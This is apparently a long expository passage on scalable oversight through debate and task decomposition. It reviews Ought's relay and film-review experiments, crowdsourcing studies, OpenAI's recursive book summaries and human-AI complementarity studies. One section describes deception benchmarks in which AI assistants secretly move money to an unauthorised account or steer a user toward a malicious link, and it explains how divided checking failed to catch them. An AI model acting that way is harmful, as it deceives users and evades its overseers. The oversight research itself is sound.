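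The game also assumes that what the players reveal is genuine. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is not useful if the judge never sees the coin. Their central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they regard whether this is true as a question for experiments.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which the judge was a small image classifier. From six randomly chosen non-black pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and from four pixels, 48.2%. In the debate game, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could choose whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and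 won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player won only 74.4% and 59.7%, so much of the honest player's advantage came from making the liar commit to one digit.

The evidence from human players is informal. OpenAI found that the honest player tended to win. But people find it hard to make up a detailed lie, so staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. A trained AI system may be much better at making up such lies, which makes these games weak evidence about debates between AI systems.

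Revealing a pixel can settle a dispute about its colour, but the players may agree on every colour and still disagree about what the image shows. One person who played several times found it almost impossible to prove with a single pixel that a cat had whiskers, because white fur and reflected light look much the same. The same player once won by pointing out that the animal's tortoiseshell coat never occurs in dogs. A judge who didn't know this would have had to take it on trust, and a liar could have made up a similar claim that no pixel would disprove.

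Dai thought the game would work only for categories whose differences people can explain. He suggested replacing the cat and the dog with photographs of two people who look alike. Someone who knows them both can tell at a glance which one is in the picture but often can't say how, so she has no claim to break down into smaller ones.

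## What happened when each person saw only a piece?

Dai's examples show that dividing a task can leave people unable to use a skill, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Researchers can find out by giving people one piece of a real task at a time and checking how well the group does. Ought, whose plans depended on isolated workers reasoning well together, tried this with programming puzzles and then with film reviews.

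### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay for programmers, an idea that came from the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

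Each player had ten minutes to work on a problem and could write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over both. The relay ended when somebody found the answer the website accepted.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, in 288 ten-minute turns. Goldhaber and Evans thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems. But they made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient. Fifteen of the 40 problems also got five turns or fewer, at most 50 minutes of work, so some of those relays had barely started.

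In the longest relay, 41 players spent almost seven hours writing a program to count numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. The program kept track of which digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly marked a number's first digit as missing. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly long program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that.

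Other relays went better. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the answer in three attempts. On another, the answer after 13 attempts was off by only 0.00000001, but the website still counted it as wrong. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes named a clear next step. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. On other problems, the participant opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading.

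Longer turns would probably have helped a lot. Suppose catching up takes eight minutes. A ten-minute turn then leaves two minutes for new work, so an hour of new work takes 30 players and five hours. With half-hour turns, it takes three players and less than an hour and a half. Better notes would have a similar effect, and some players spent their turns tidying the document for whoever came next. But more explanation isn't always better. Goldhaber and Evans point to an experiment in which people could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool. Passing on a theory of how it worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because she stopped experimenting too soon.

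The relay is weak evidence about narrow views, because Ought limited players' time but not what they could look at. A player could open any page of the notes and any line of the program, much like Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer, who has at least 15 minutes. Unlike people in a tree, players couldn't ask someone a subquestion and wait for the reply. When a reader asked Goldhaber what the relay had taught him about factored cognition, he answered that there wasn't much to conclude. He couldn't tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

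### One step of an argument

Ought's next published experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested whether people could tell true claims about a film review from false ones when each person saw only one step of an argument.

An Ought employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim had to be clear-cut, with a chance of being true of at least 90% or at most 10%. The same employee then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, with a few subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second employee, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

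The judges never saw the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Those judging a subclaim saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals, while a review could run to 5,000 characters. This view is narrow, but 400 characters is still far from low-bandwidth in Saunders's sense.

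Ought collected at least four judgements of every step for 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It accepted a claim only if every step of the argument passed. To decide whether a step passed, it took a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates and compared it with a threshold. The 50th percentile is the median estimate, and the 1st is close to the estimate of the most sceptical judge. The table gives the results for arguments with subclaims. (The counts in the lower three rows follow from the precision and recall that Ought published.)

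| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have given 51% correct verdicts. The top row looks much better than that, but Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Such tuning makes any method look better than it is. For example, judges who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, were no better than chance, and when they had to call each claim true or false, they judged 20 of 51 correctly. After tuning, those judges accepted only two claims, both of them true.

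The method in the top row also gives almost every judge a veto. An argument received about 32 judgements on average, and one very low estimate was usually enough to reject the claim. This rejected nearly all the false claims and more than half of the true ones. Some steps had more judges than others, which made them more likely to have a very sceptical one, and Ought didn't control for this.

The evidence that the judges noticed bad steps is somewhat better. Nine of the arguments for false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. If Ought had fixed those cut-offs in advance, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 100 times. But the judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, even when it was false.

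### Why the judges went wrong

Ought reviewed by hand each mistake made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted, one more than the table implies. The two most common causes were that judges overlooked missing evidence and that single steps were still too complicated. Each contributed to eight of the nine cases.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which someone who read nothing else would reasonably take to describe teenagers. Anyone who reads the whole review can tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, because one of the group has finished college and other details also suggest they are adults. But no 200-character quotation contained enough of those details to correct the impression.

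Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political, that China had banned it, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement, so the argument had a gap. The employee who wrote the rebuttals knew this but could reply only with quotations, which couldn't show that the argument was missing something.

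True claims failed for similar reasons. For six of the 12 that the judges rejected, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may show that a film is good by spending a paragraph on what its heroine puts up with, without ever praising the film. Mistakes by the employees who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so some were unrelated to the narrow view.

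The people who needed the missing information couldn't see it, as with the remarks about trains in the novel. Ought suggested letting the second employee make claims in rebuttals, which would have exposed the gap in the argument about China. Listing the clues to the activists' ages would take more space or more steps.

### What the film reviews could not show

Ought's experiment found that people who each see only one step can get a little use out of it. It couldn't measure what they lost by not seeing the rest, because Ought had no comparison group of judges who read the whole review, or even the whole argument, before giving a verdict. Only the employees read everything, and Ought used their opinions as the answer key.

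The experiment also could not show whether dividing the argument further helps. Ought tested a shorter version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, without subclaims. With its own tuned settings, this version accepted nine of 25 true claims and two of 26 false ones, almost the same result as the version with subclaims. Ought would have needed more than a thousand reviews for each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points, or somewhat fewer if it used the same reviews for both. The comparison also favoured the longer version, whose judges sometimes saw up to 200 more characters.

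Ought itself listed further problems. Its employees knew the experiment's purpose and picked claims that suited arguments of this size. Many judges saw more than one step of the same argument, although Ought asked about this and dropped the judgements of people who said it had affected them. Ought reported collecting 2,722 judgements, but not how many people made them.

The experiment also leaves out much of what factored cognition would require. People who had read the whole review chose the subclaims and quotations, and only the judges were limited to a piece of it. As in the debates about cats and dogs, nobody had to find the important passage without knowing what it was for.

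### Receipts, fables and encyclopedia articles

Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which companies give small online jobs to many people, have been dividing work for longer. Some of their results are clearly positive.

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave 110 online workers one of three jobs: adding up a receipt, sorting seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, or typing out 30 seconds of an audiobook of Aesop's fables. Each worker did their job both whole and in pieces, in random order. When split up, the receipt became a series of single additions to a running total, the sorting became choices between two lines, and the recording became five short clips.

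People made fewer mistakes on all three jobs when the work was split into pieces. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a wrong total on a receipt fell from about 10% to 5%. About 77% of the workers found the pieces easier. The work took longer overall, but the increase wasn't significant for the recording, perhaps because people already paused it as they typed. The extra time for the receipt was about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, but 19 in its model. Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the work with small arithmetic problems, and found weak evidence that interruptions delayed people less when they worked in pieces.

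All three jobs divide cleanly. A running total contains everything the next addition needs from the earlier items, and whether one line has more odd numbers than another doesn't depend on the other five. The same person also did every piece, so nobody had to rely on a stranger's notes. The experiment therefore supports dividing a task into simple steps, but it gives no reason to hide the rest of the task from whoever does them. As with the people who split up their numerical estimates, the researchers decided how to divide the work.

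In *CrowdForge*, Kittur, Smus and colleagues (2011) did use strangers, giving online workers the harder job of writing encyclopedia articles together. As Smus describes it, the work began with an outline. For each heading, workers collected facts and combined them into a paragraph, and a final step merged the paragraphs. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, the writers never spoke to one another, yet their articles compared favourably with articles by single authors and with entries in the Simple English Wikipedia.

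This is encouraging, but encyclopedia articles suit the method. They have a familiar outline, and one section rarely depends on the wording of another. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the raters were also online workers, who had taken no part in the writing and used a rubric for grading papers. Such a rubric covers things like flow and content, and a rater could easily give a high mark to an article whose second and fifth paragraphs contradict each other.

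Fixed divisions of work do worse when the goal changes partway through. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that workflows, which set out the steps in advance, constrain complex work. 1cademy's notes on the paper, *Implications for Future Design*, describe workflows as poorly suited to unpredictable situations that need open-ended adaptation, but still useful for the structure they provide. For example, if the facts collected for an article show that one heading rests on a misunderstanding, a single author would drop the heading, but a worker whose whole job is to turn those facts into a paragraph will still write the paragraph.

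### When not to divide

Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, try to state when dividing a task is worth it. Their subject is annotation, in which people or models mark up texts for researchers, for example by finding every name and labelling it as a person, a place or a company. They estimate how demanding a division is by adding up four costs over all the subtasks:

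load = Σ (w₁ × things to find + w₂ × possible answers + w₃ × text to read + w₄ × categories to consider)

The weights w₁ to w₄ describe how much each kind of demand burdens a particular annotator. Gandhi and Strubell recommend dividing a task if the total load of the parts is no greater than the load of the whole.

Dividing a task helps mainly by reducing the number of possible answers. A 20-word sentence contains 210 runs of consecutive words, any of which could be a name, so there are 2²¹⁰ ways to mark it up, even with only one category. If the sentence has 120 characters and the annotator first just clicks somewhere inside each name, there are 2¹²⁰ possible answers. Finding where each name begins and ends is then a small separate task. Gandhi and Strubell generally advise finding things first and describing them afterwards. Their earlier experiments support this for finding names and for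 working out which phrases refer to the same thing.

Gandhi and Strubell also give an example of dividing too far. After finding the names, an annotator answers a separate yes-or-no question for each pairing of name and category. A text of 1,000 words with 30 names and ten categories produces 300 questions. If no name is longer than 20 characters, the material to process rises from 1,000 units to 2,500 by their count, because people keep rereading the same passages. They didn't test this example. Taken literally, their formula would almost always favor dividing, since no plausible weight on reading could outweigh the difference between 2²¹⁰ and 2¹²⁰, so it is more useful as a reminder of what to count than as a calculation.

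The formula also assumes that completing all the subtasks completes the whole task. This is reasonable for names in a sentence, but it was false in the case of the high-school activists, where the judges could assess the quotations sensibly and still get the answer wrong.

### The case from ordinary companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Ought hardly needed to run the relay. In a 2022 post that he called an uncharitable rant and not his considered view, he argued that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide intellectual work. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but bureaucracies are still incompetent because good coordination is scarce. He also gave the example of a business owner working with a lawyer on a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law,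 but Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract than the two of them would together.

Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, including production lines and much of what competitive markets do. He objected that an alignment plan built on decomposition needs nearly every problem to divide well, and that one important subproblem that doesn't could spoil the result. An engineer who agreed with him said that on his projects, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once somebody realised that the customer needed something else. Ten specialists could find such solutions only by constantly explaining their work to one another.

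A participant in the relay told Wentworth that players spent their turns catching up and repeating earlier work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans mention no such person, and they describe players building on one another's work in Prize Strings. Players solved only four problems, which is too few to establish much of a pattern either way.

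Several people replied that companies are a poor guide. Dai pointed out that economists blame most organisational inefficiency on people wanting different things, whereas a tree of copies would share one goal. Wentworth answered that the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though hardly anyone played politics. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped. Sharing a goal hadn't given them an easy way to tell one another what their activities cost.

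### Can a small tree show that a large one fails?

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person on a problem that one person could solve in about five hours. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems. He was still fairly optimistic about decomposition, partly because an amplified system could be far larger than any company. After 100 rounds of amplification in which each worker can ask two subquestions, the system approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organisation can.

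A small tree can fail at a task that is easy for a large one. If the search for a word in a book stopped after two halvings instead of 17, each person at the bottom would have to search 25,000 words, far more than she could read in 15 minutes. Someone who saw only this shallow version might conclude that people can't search a book by splitting it up.

Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any failing method by saying it might work at an enormous size. This is a fair complaint. If failures in small trees don't count against the idea, some other result must be able to. The obvious test is whether results improve with depth, since a method that works only at 17 levels should usually do a little better at four levels than at three. Ought hoped to show this improvement, but its experiments with film reviews didn't clearly show whether it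 occurs.

Shah's other main argument is that practice takes less effort per worker when copies of one model fill every position. In a company, every employee has to learn how to work with the others, so a sophisticated procedure takes more total effort to teach as the number of people grows. With copies of one model, developers have to work out the procedure only once, so they can develop a much better one. Wentworth found this convincing and added that if so much depends on practice, testing practised procedures on people should be a high priority.

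None of the experiments tested people who had spent months refining a way of working together. The relay used volunteers who mostly played a few turns each, and the film reviews used judges who disagreed about what the task required. Wentworth's pessimism is therefore well supported for unpractised strangers with ten minutes each, but much less so for practised groups. The crowd workers did well when somebody else had already found a good way to divide the task, but whether practised groups could find one themselves is still an open question.

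A proper test would take many more judgements. Ought wanted to try arguments five levels deep, and its two-level arguments had about four steps each. If five-level arguments branched in the same way, each would have about 155 steps, and judging 49 of them as thoroughly would take about 57,000 judgements instead of 1,552. Ought lists no later experiment with people among its work on factored cognition. The next entries after the film reviews, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for dividing questions among language models.

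## What happens when people check AI work in pieces?

In 2021, a year after Ought published its results on film reviews, OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels under the supervision of people who hadn't read them. Christiano helped to manage the team. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the project, which was the first large trial of training a model through decomposition. Earlier projects had used the method only on simple algorithmic tasks or with a single level of subquestions.

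### A tree of summaries

The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in about 1,500 words at a time, and the novels averaged more than 100,000. So the team summarised each book in stages:

1. A program cut the book into short passages.
2. The model summarised each passage, usually in a fifth to a tenth of its length.
3. The program joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarised the result.
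4. The program and the model repeated this until a single summary was left.

Three rounds of summarising summaries were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. For background, the program also showed the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

OpenAI trained labellers, who wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. The labellers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, which took a third as long as writing one, and OpenAI used their choices to train the model by reinforcement learning. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised. At the bottom of the tree this was a passage from the book, and higher up it was a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if the labellers had read the entire book.

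For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Each labeller wrote a summary and rated the other's and the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's were much worse. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, by a model trained only by imitation, mentions that a woman called Laura has breast cancer, then moves on to the Middle East without explaining who she is.

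The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. This is expected, because a labeller judging one step doesn't penalise it for mistakes the model made lower in the tree. Training on more of the tree didn't solve the problem, since a model trained on whole trees did about as well as one trained only on the opening passages of books and their joint summary.

### A dance or a marriage

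In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller who reads the same passage may see no error. One level up, another labeller reads that there was a proposal and approves a summary that mentions it. The mistake can therefore reach the final summary even though both labellers did their job properly.

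Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where a detail becomes important only later, and with love or resentment that builds up through hints too small to include in any chapter summary. They thought the tree made mistakes easier to find, since a person who doubts a statement can trace it back to the original text. In this case, though, that would lead her to the passage that misled the model, and she would have to read further to find the dance.

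Each level also dropped information that a reader might need. When Wu and colleagues had a separate model answer questions about books and film scripts, it did better with the summaries one level below the top than with the final summary.

Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree to summarise one. The person checking the summary still needs help if she hasn't read the book, but a model that has read all of it can now point her to the dance, which GPT-3 could not do.

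### Sending the doubtful pieces to people

OpenAI's program cut up every book in the same way, but in a more recent experiment an AI model decided how to divide each question and which pieces needed a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and AI could do better together than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and gave them to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to online workers.

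The researchers dropped one source because the model got almost all of its questions right. On the 952 test questions from the other eight sources, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of three people scored 49.9%. The people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of these questions.

Xu and colleagues then tried dividing 191 questions on which the model was least confident.

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, answered each one, and gave its confidence in each answer.
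2. A person had to answer every subtask on which the model's confidence was below 80%. She could also change the other answers.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

The model made 8.86 subtasks per question on average and sent 20% of them to people. Both figures include a few questions from pilot studies. Xu and colleagues used 69 of the questions to tune their methods and reported results on the other 122. The table compares the divided procedure with a majority vote of three people who answered the whole question without AI assistance. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

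| Type of question | Questions | Right: people alone | Right: model alone | Right: divided | Change from people alone, in points | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25.0 | 0.5% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +18.2 | 32.6% |
| Web research (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | +10.0 | 48.6% |
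| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2.2 | 23.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −41.7 | 21.2% |
| Deception: SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −16.7 | 2.3% |
| Deception: Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −57.1 | 4.0% |
| Deception: Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −100.0 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | −5.7 | 20.0% |

Overall, dividing the questions did worse than leaving them to the people or to the model. Most of the changes come from very few questions. For example, the 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two correct answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textile permeability.

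People probably contributed little to the gain on the long stories. The model sent them about one subtask for every 30 questions, and the divided procedure scored the same as the model alone. Xu and colleagues say dividing the task helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5-mini reads stories better than hurried online workers, and the procedure replaced their answers with the model's.

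The web research is better evidence for dividing questions between people and AI. People answered almost half of the subtasks, and the procedure got five more questions right than the model alone and two more than the people alone. Each question depends on several linked facts, such as which politician took up a post in the year of some other event, so a person can look up each fact separately and the model can put them together.

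The science questions are harder to split into separate parts. The only one answered correctly was about a sequence of chemical reactions, which already came in steps. The other 11 required satisfying several expert constraints at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. On some of them, the model confidently answered every subtask itself and still reached the wrong conclusion. The size of the drop is uncertain because the correct option always came first on these questions, which may have helped people who picked the first option when unsure.

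On some logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal logic but didn't create a subtask for working out which statements could be true together, so no human checker saw the hardest step.

### Weeds, cats and a malicious link

The procedure got none of the 17 deception questions right, while the people alone got nine right. Xu and colleagues describe this result in their introduction as a change of zero, but zero was the procedure's accuracy. Each question showed a record of an AI assistant at work and asked whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, for instance, the assistant poses as a tutor while trying to get the user to do something unsafe.

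One of these tutors was helping with a garden and had a hidden goal of getting the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In a SHADE-Arena case, an assistant secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini made 14 subtasks about topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and confidently answered all of them itself. In a Web of Lies case, it checked the false claim that the assistant was defending, but the two subtasks it sent to a person concerned sources and other possible motives. None of the subtasks was about whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

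Scoring zero on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing. About a third of the records in the full collections were innocent, so a system that always answered "no" should have got some right. The final answers may often have been about the garden.

The interface showed people the original question next to the subtasks, so they didn't have a narrow view. But someone who spotted the malicious link had no subtask in which to report it. Dividing a question badly can therefore leave a person's knowledge unused even when she can see the whole question.

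Other participants got the whole question along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. By majority vote, they got 13 of the 17 deception questions right. Across all 122 questions, though, this help raised individual accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by only 5.3 where it was wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

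Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's conduct, for example whether its behaviour in a section fits its stated goal. They also propose dropping the subtasks for deception and showing people the full conversation with suspicious parts highlighted. A reader could then go through it in order and judge each section in context. The second idea seems better, but it depends on the model highlighting the right parts. On these three collections, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right, and a person in a hurry may skip whatever the model leaves unmarked.

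### Reminding people of the goal

Five months later, a team with several of the same members tried re-grounding. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a version of Google's Gemini state the overall objective before dividing the task and explain why each subtask mattered. A person then reviewed the combined answer. The 3,957 questions covered deception, unsafe actions by AI agents, bias, factual accuracy and other safety topics. The study had 416 participants, some of whom worked without AI assistance.

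The accuracy of a three-person majority vote rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the divided task. This small gain combines an 11.5-point rise in people's accuracy where Gemini's own answer was right with a fall from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong. Gemini was wrong on roughly 37% of the questions, so people could have corrected it on about 8% of all questions, down from about 13%.

This matters more to an overseer than the average does. If she agrees with the model whether it is right or wrong, developers learn little from her verdict that they didn't already know from the model. Errors that people and models share also limit what a vote can achieve. When people checked detailed plans for unsafe actions, they recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help and 84.9% of the time with the divided task, though they became better at approving safe plans.

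The way the work was shared probably contributed. On questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people mostly read the model's answers and decided whether to object. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between their conditions don't establish what the assistance caused. But the same pattern appeared when they gave people three candidate answers from another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. People's accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

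These results complicate a finding from Xu and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which people who worked on subtasks didn't favour the model's answers in this way. Xu and colleagues thought this might be because the participants hadn't seen those answers, but they describe an interface that displayed the model's answer with each subtask. The apparent lack of deference may partly reflect the divided procedure's poor results on the science and deception questions, where it got one of 29 right and the model alone got 18. Those results could have hidden a tendency to follow the model on the other questions.

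### Quotations without a verdict

People can make better use of an AI assistant if it shows them what it found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate.

The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

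The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right more often than the AI (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Only the version limited to search results and selected quotations clearly helped, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. On sentences where the AI's verdict was right, people improved from 71.3% to 79.3%, and where it was wrong, they did no worse than without help. Adding the list of claims, the reasoning and the verdict made people even more accurate when the AI was right but significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained nothing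 overall. Showing the case for each verdict side by side made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The AI's division of the sentence into claims was useful for finding evidence, but people did best when they read the quotations and judged the sentence as a whole, without seeing the division. They used the AI much as a journal editor uses a research assistant. This avoids the problem with the gardening subtasks because the person always answers the question that matters.

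When several people voted on each sentence with the quotations to help them, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people had become much better at the task, and their votes without any help brought the combined system to 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone.

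Fact-checking is also easy to divide. A sentence's accuracy rarely depends on a hint twenty pages earlier, and Jain and colleagues chose single sentences because the right answers were easier to establish. A reply can still mislead even if every sentence is true, for example by leaving out a drug's main side effect.

### Specialists who rule out their own field

Most of the people in these experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the subject. Some questions need several kinds of expertise, so even a specialist may not know the answer. A cardiologist who reads a patient's notes may be unable to name the disease but quite sure that the heart isn't the problem.

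In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers. They assume multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask her whether the option in her field is correct. If she says yes, they know the right answer, and if she says no, they know one wrong answer, which statisticians call a complementary label.

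The specialist can read the whole question, and her job is small only because she has to judge a single option.

Suppose there are K options, and q is the share of the "no" questions on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of the AI's accuracy A is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

When a question has four options, each specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, so she catches a third of the AI's mistakes on average. If the AI picks the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions, it is wrong on about 30%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

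A "no" contains less information than a right answer, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of n right answers, it takes

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

complementary labels. In the example this is nearly four times as many. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues met this problem with Japanese financial reports, which the AI had to sort into 16 industries. On the smaller set of reports, the estimate from complementary labels was 10.8% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. On a large collection of medical abstracts, complementary labels gave 68.8% and right answers gave 70.4%. Yin and colleagues also give formulas for combining both kinds of label, which usually made the estimates steadier.

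Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers instead of asking actual specialists, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists would sometimes rule out their own field by mistake. If they did this in 5% of the cases that belonged to their field, independently of the AI's mistakes, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 67%. That error is tolerable, but the mistakes may not be independent, since specialists and AI systems may well find the same cases difficult.

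The method estimates how often a system is right over many questions, but it can't settle whether a particular answer is right unless the specialist happens to say yes or to rule out the option the AI chose. A hospital could use it to choose between two diagnostic systems, but a doctor with one patient would learn much less from it. Developers can also use the estimate as a training signal. Yin and colleagues used such labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed several hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

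The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that people could turn some open-ended problems into this form. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the bug comes from theirs. But if the bug lies in how two parts work together, every engineer may correctly rule out her own part.

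## How much accuracy do language models lose when each step is isolated?

Researchers can't easily measure how much a person loses by seeing only a piece of a question, because she can't forget the whole question once she has read it. They have to compare different people, or the same people on different questions. With a language model, they can run the same step twice, with and without the original question in its context, and keep everything else the same.

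Models are an imperfect stand-in for people, though, because they make different mistakes. Twenty copies of one model, each working on its own subquestion, have the same blind spots, which twenty people would not. Even different models can fail in the same places. *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 221 spreadsheet tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 86 of them, and the smaller GPT-5-mini failed 83 of those 86. How much accuracy models lose is therefore a poor guide to how much people would lose. The causes of the loss probably carry over better, since neither a person nor a model can use a fact that the message left out.

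### Subquestions in separate contexts

The 2023 paper *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* compared three ways of getting answers from a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The model either reasoned step by step as usual, wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context, or wrote subquestions and answered each in a new context. In the third method, the model still saw the whole question when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers.

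One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The subquestions were when each band formed, and a model can answer either one without knowing why it is being asked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections.

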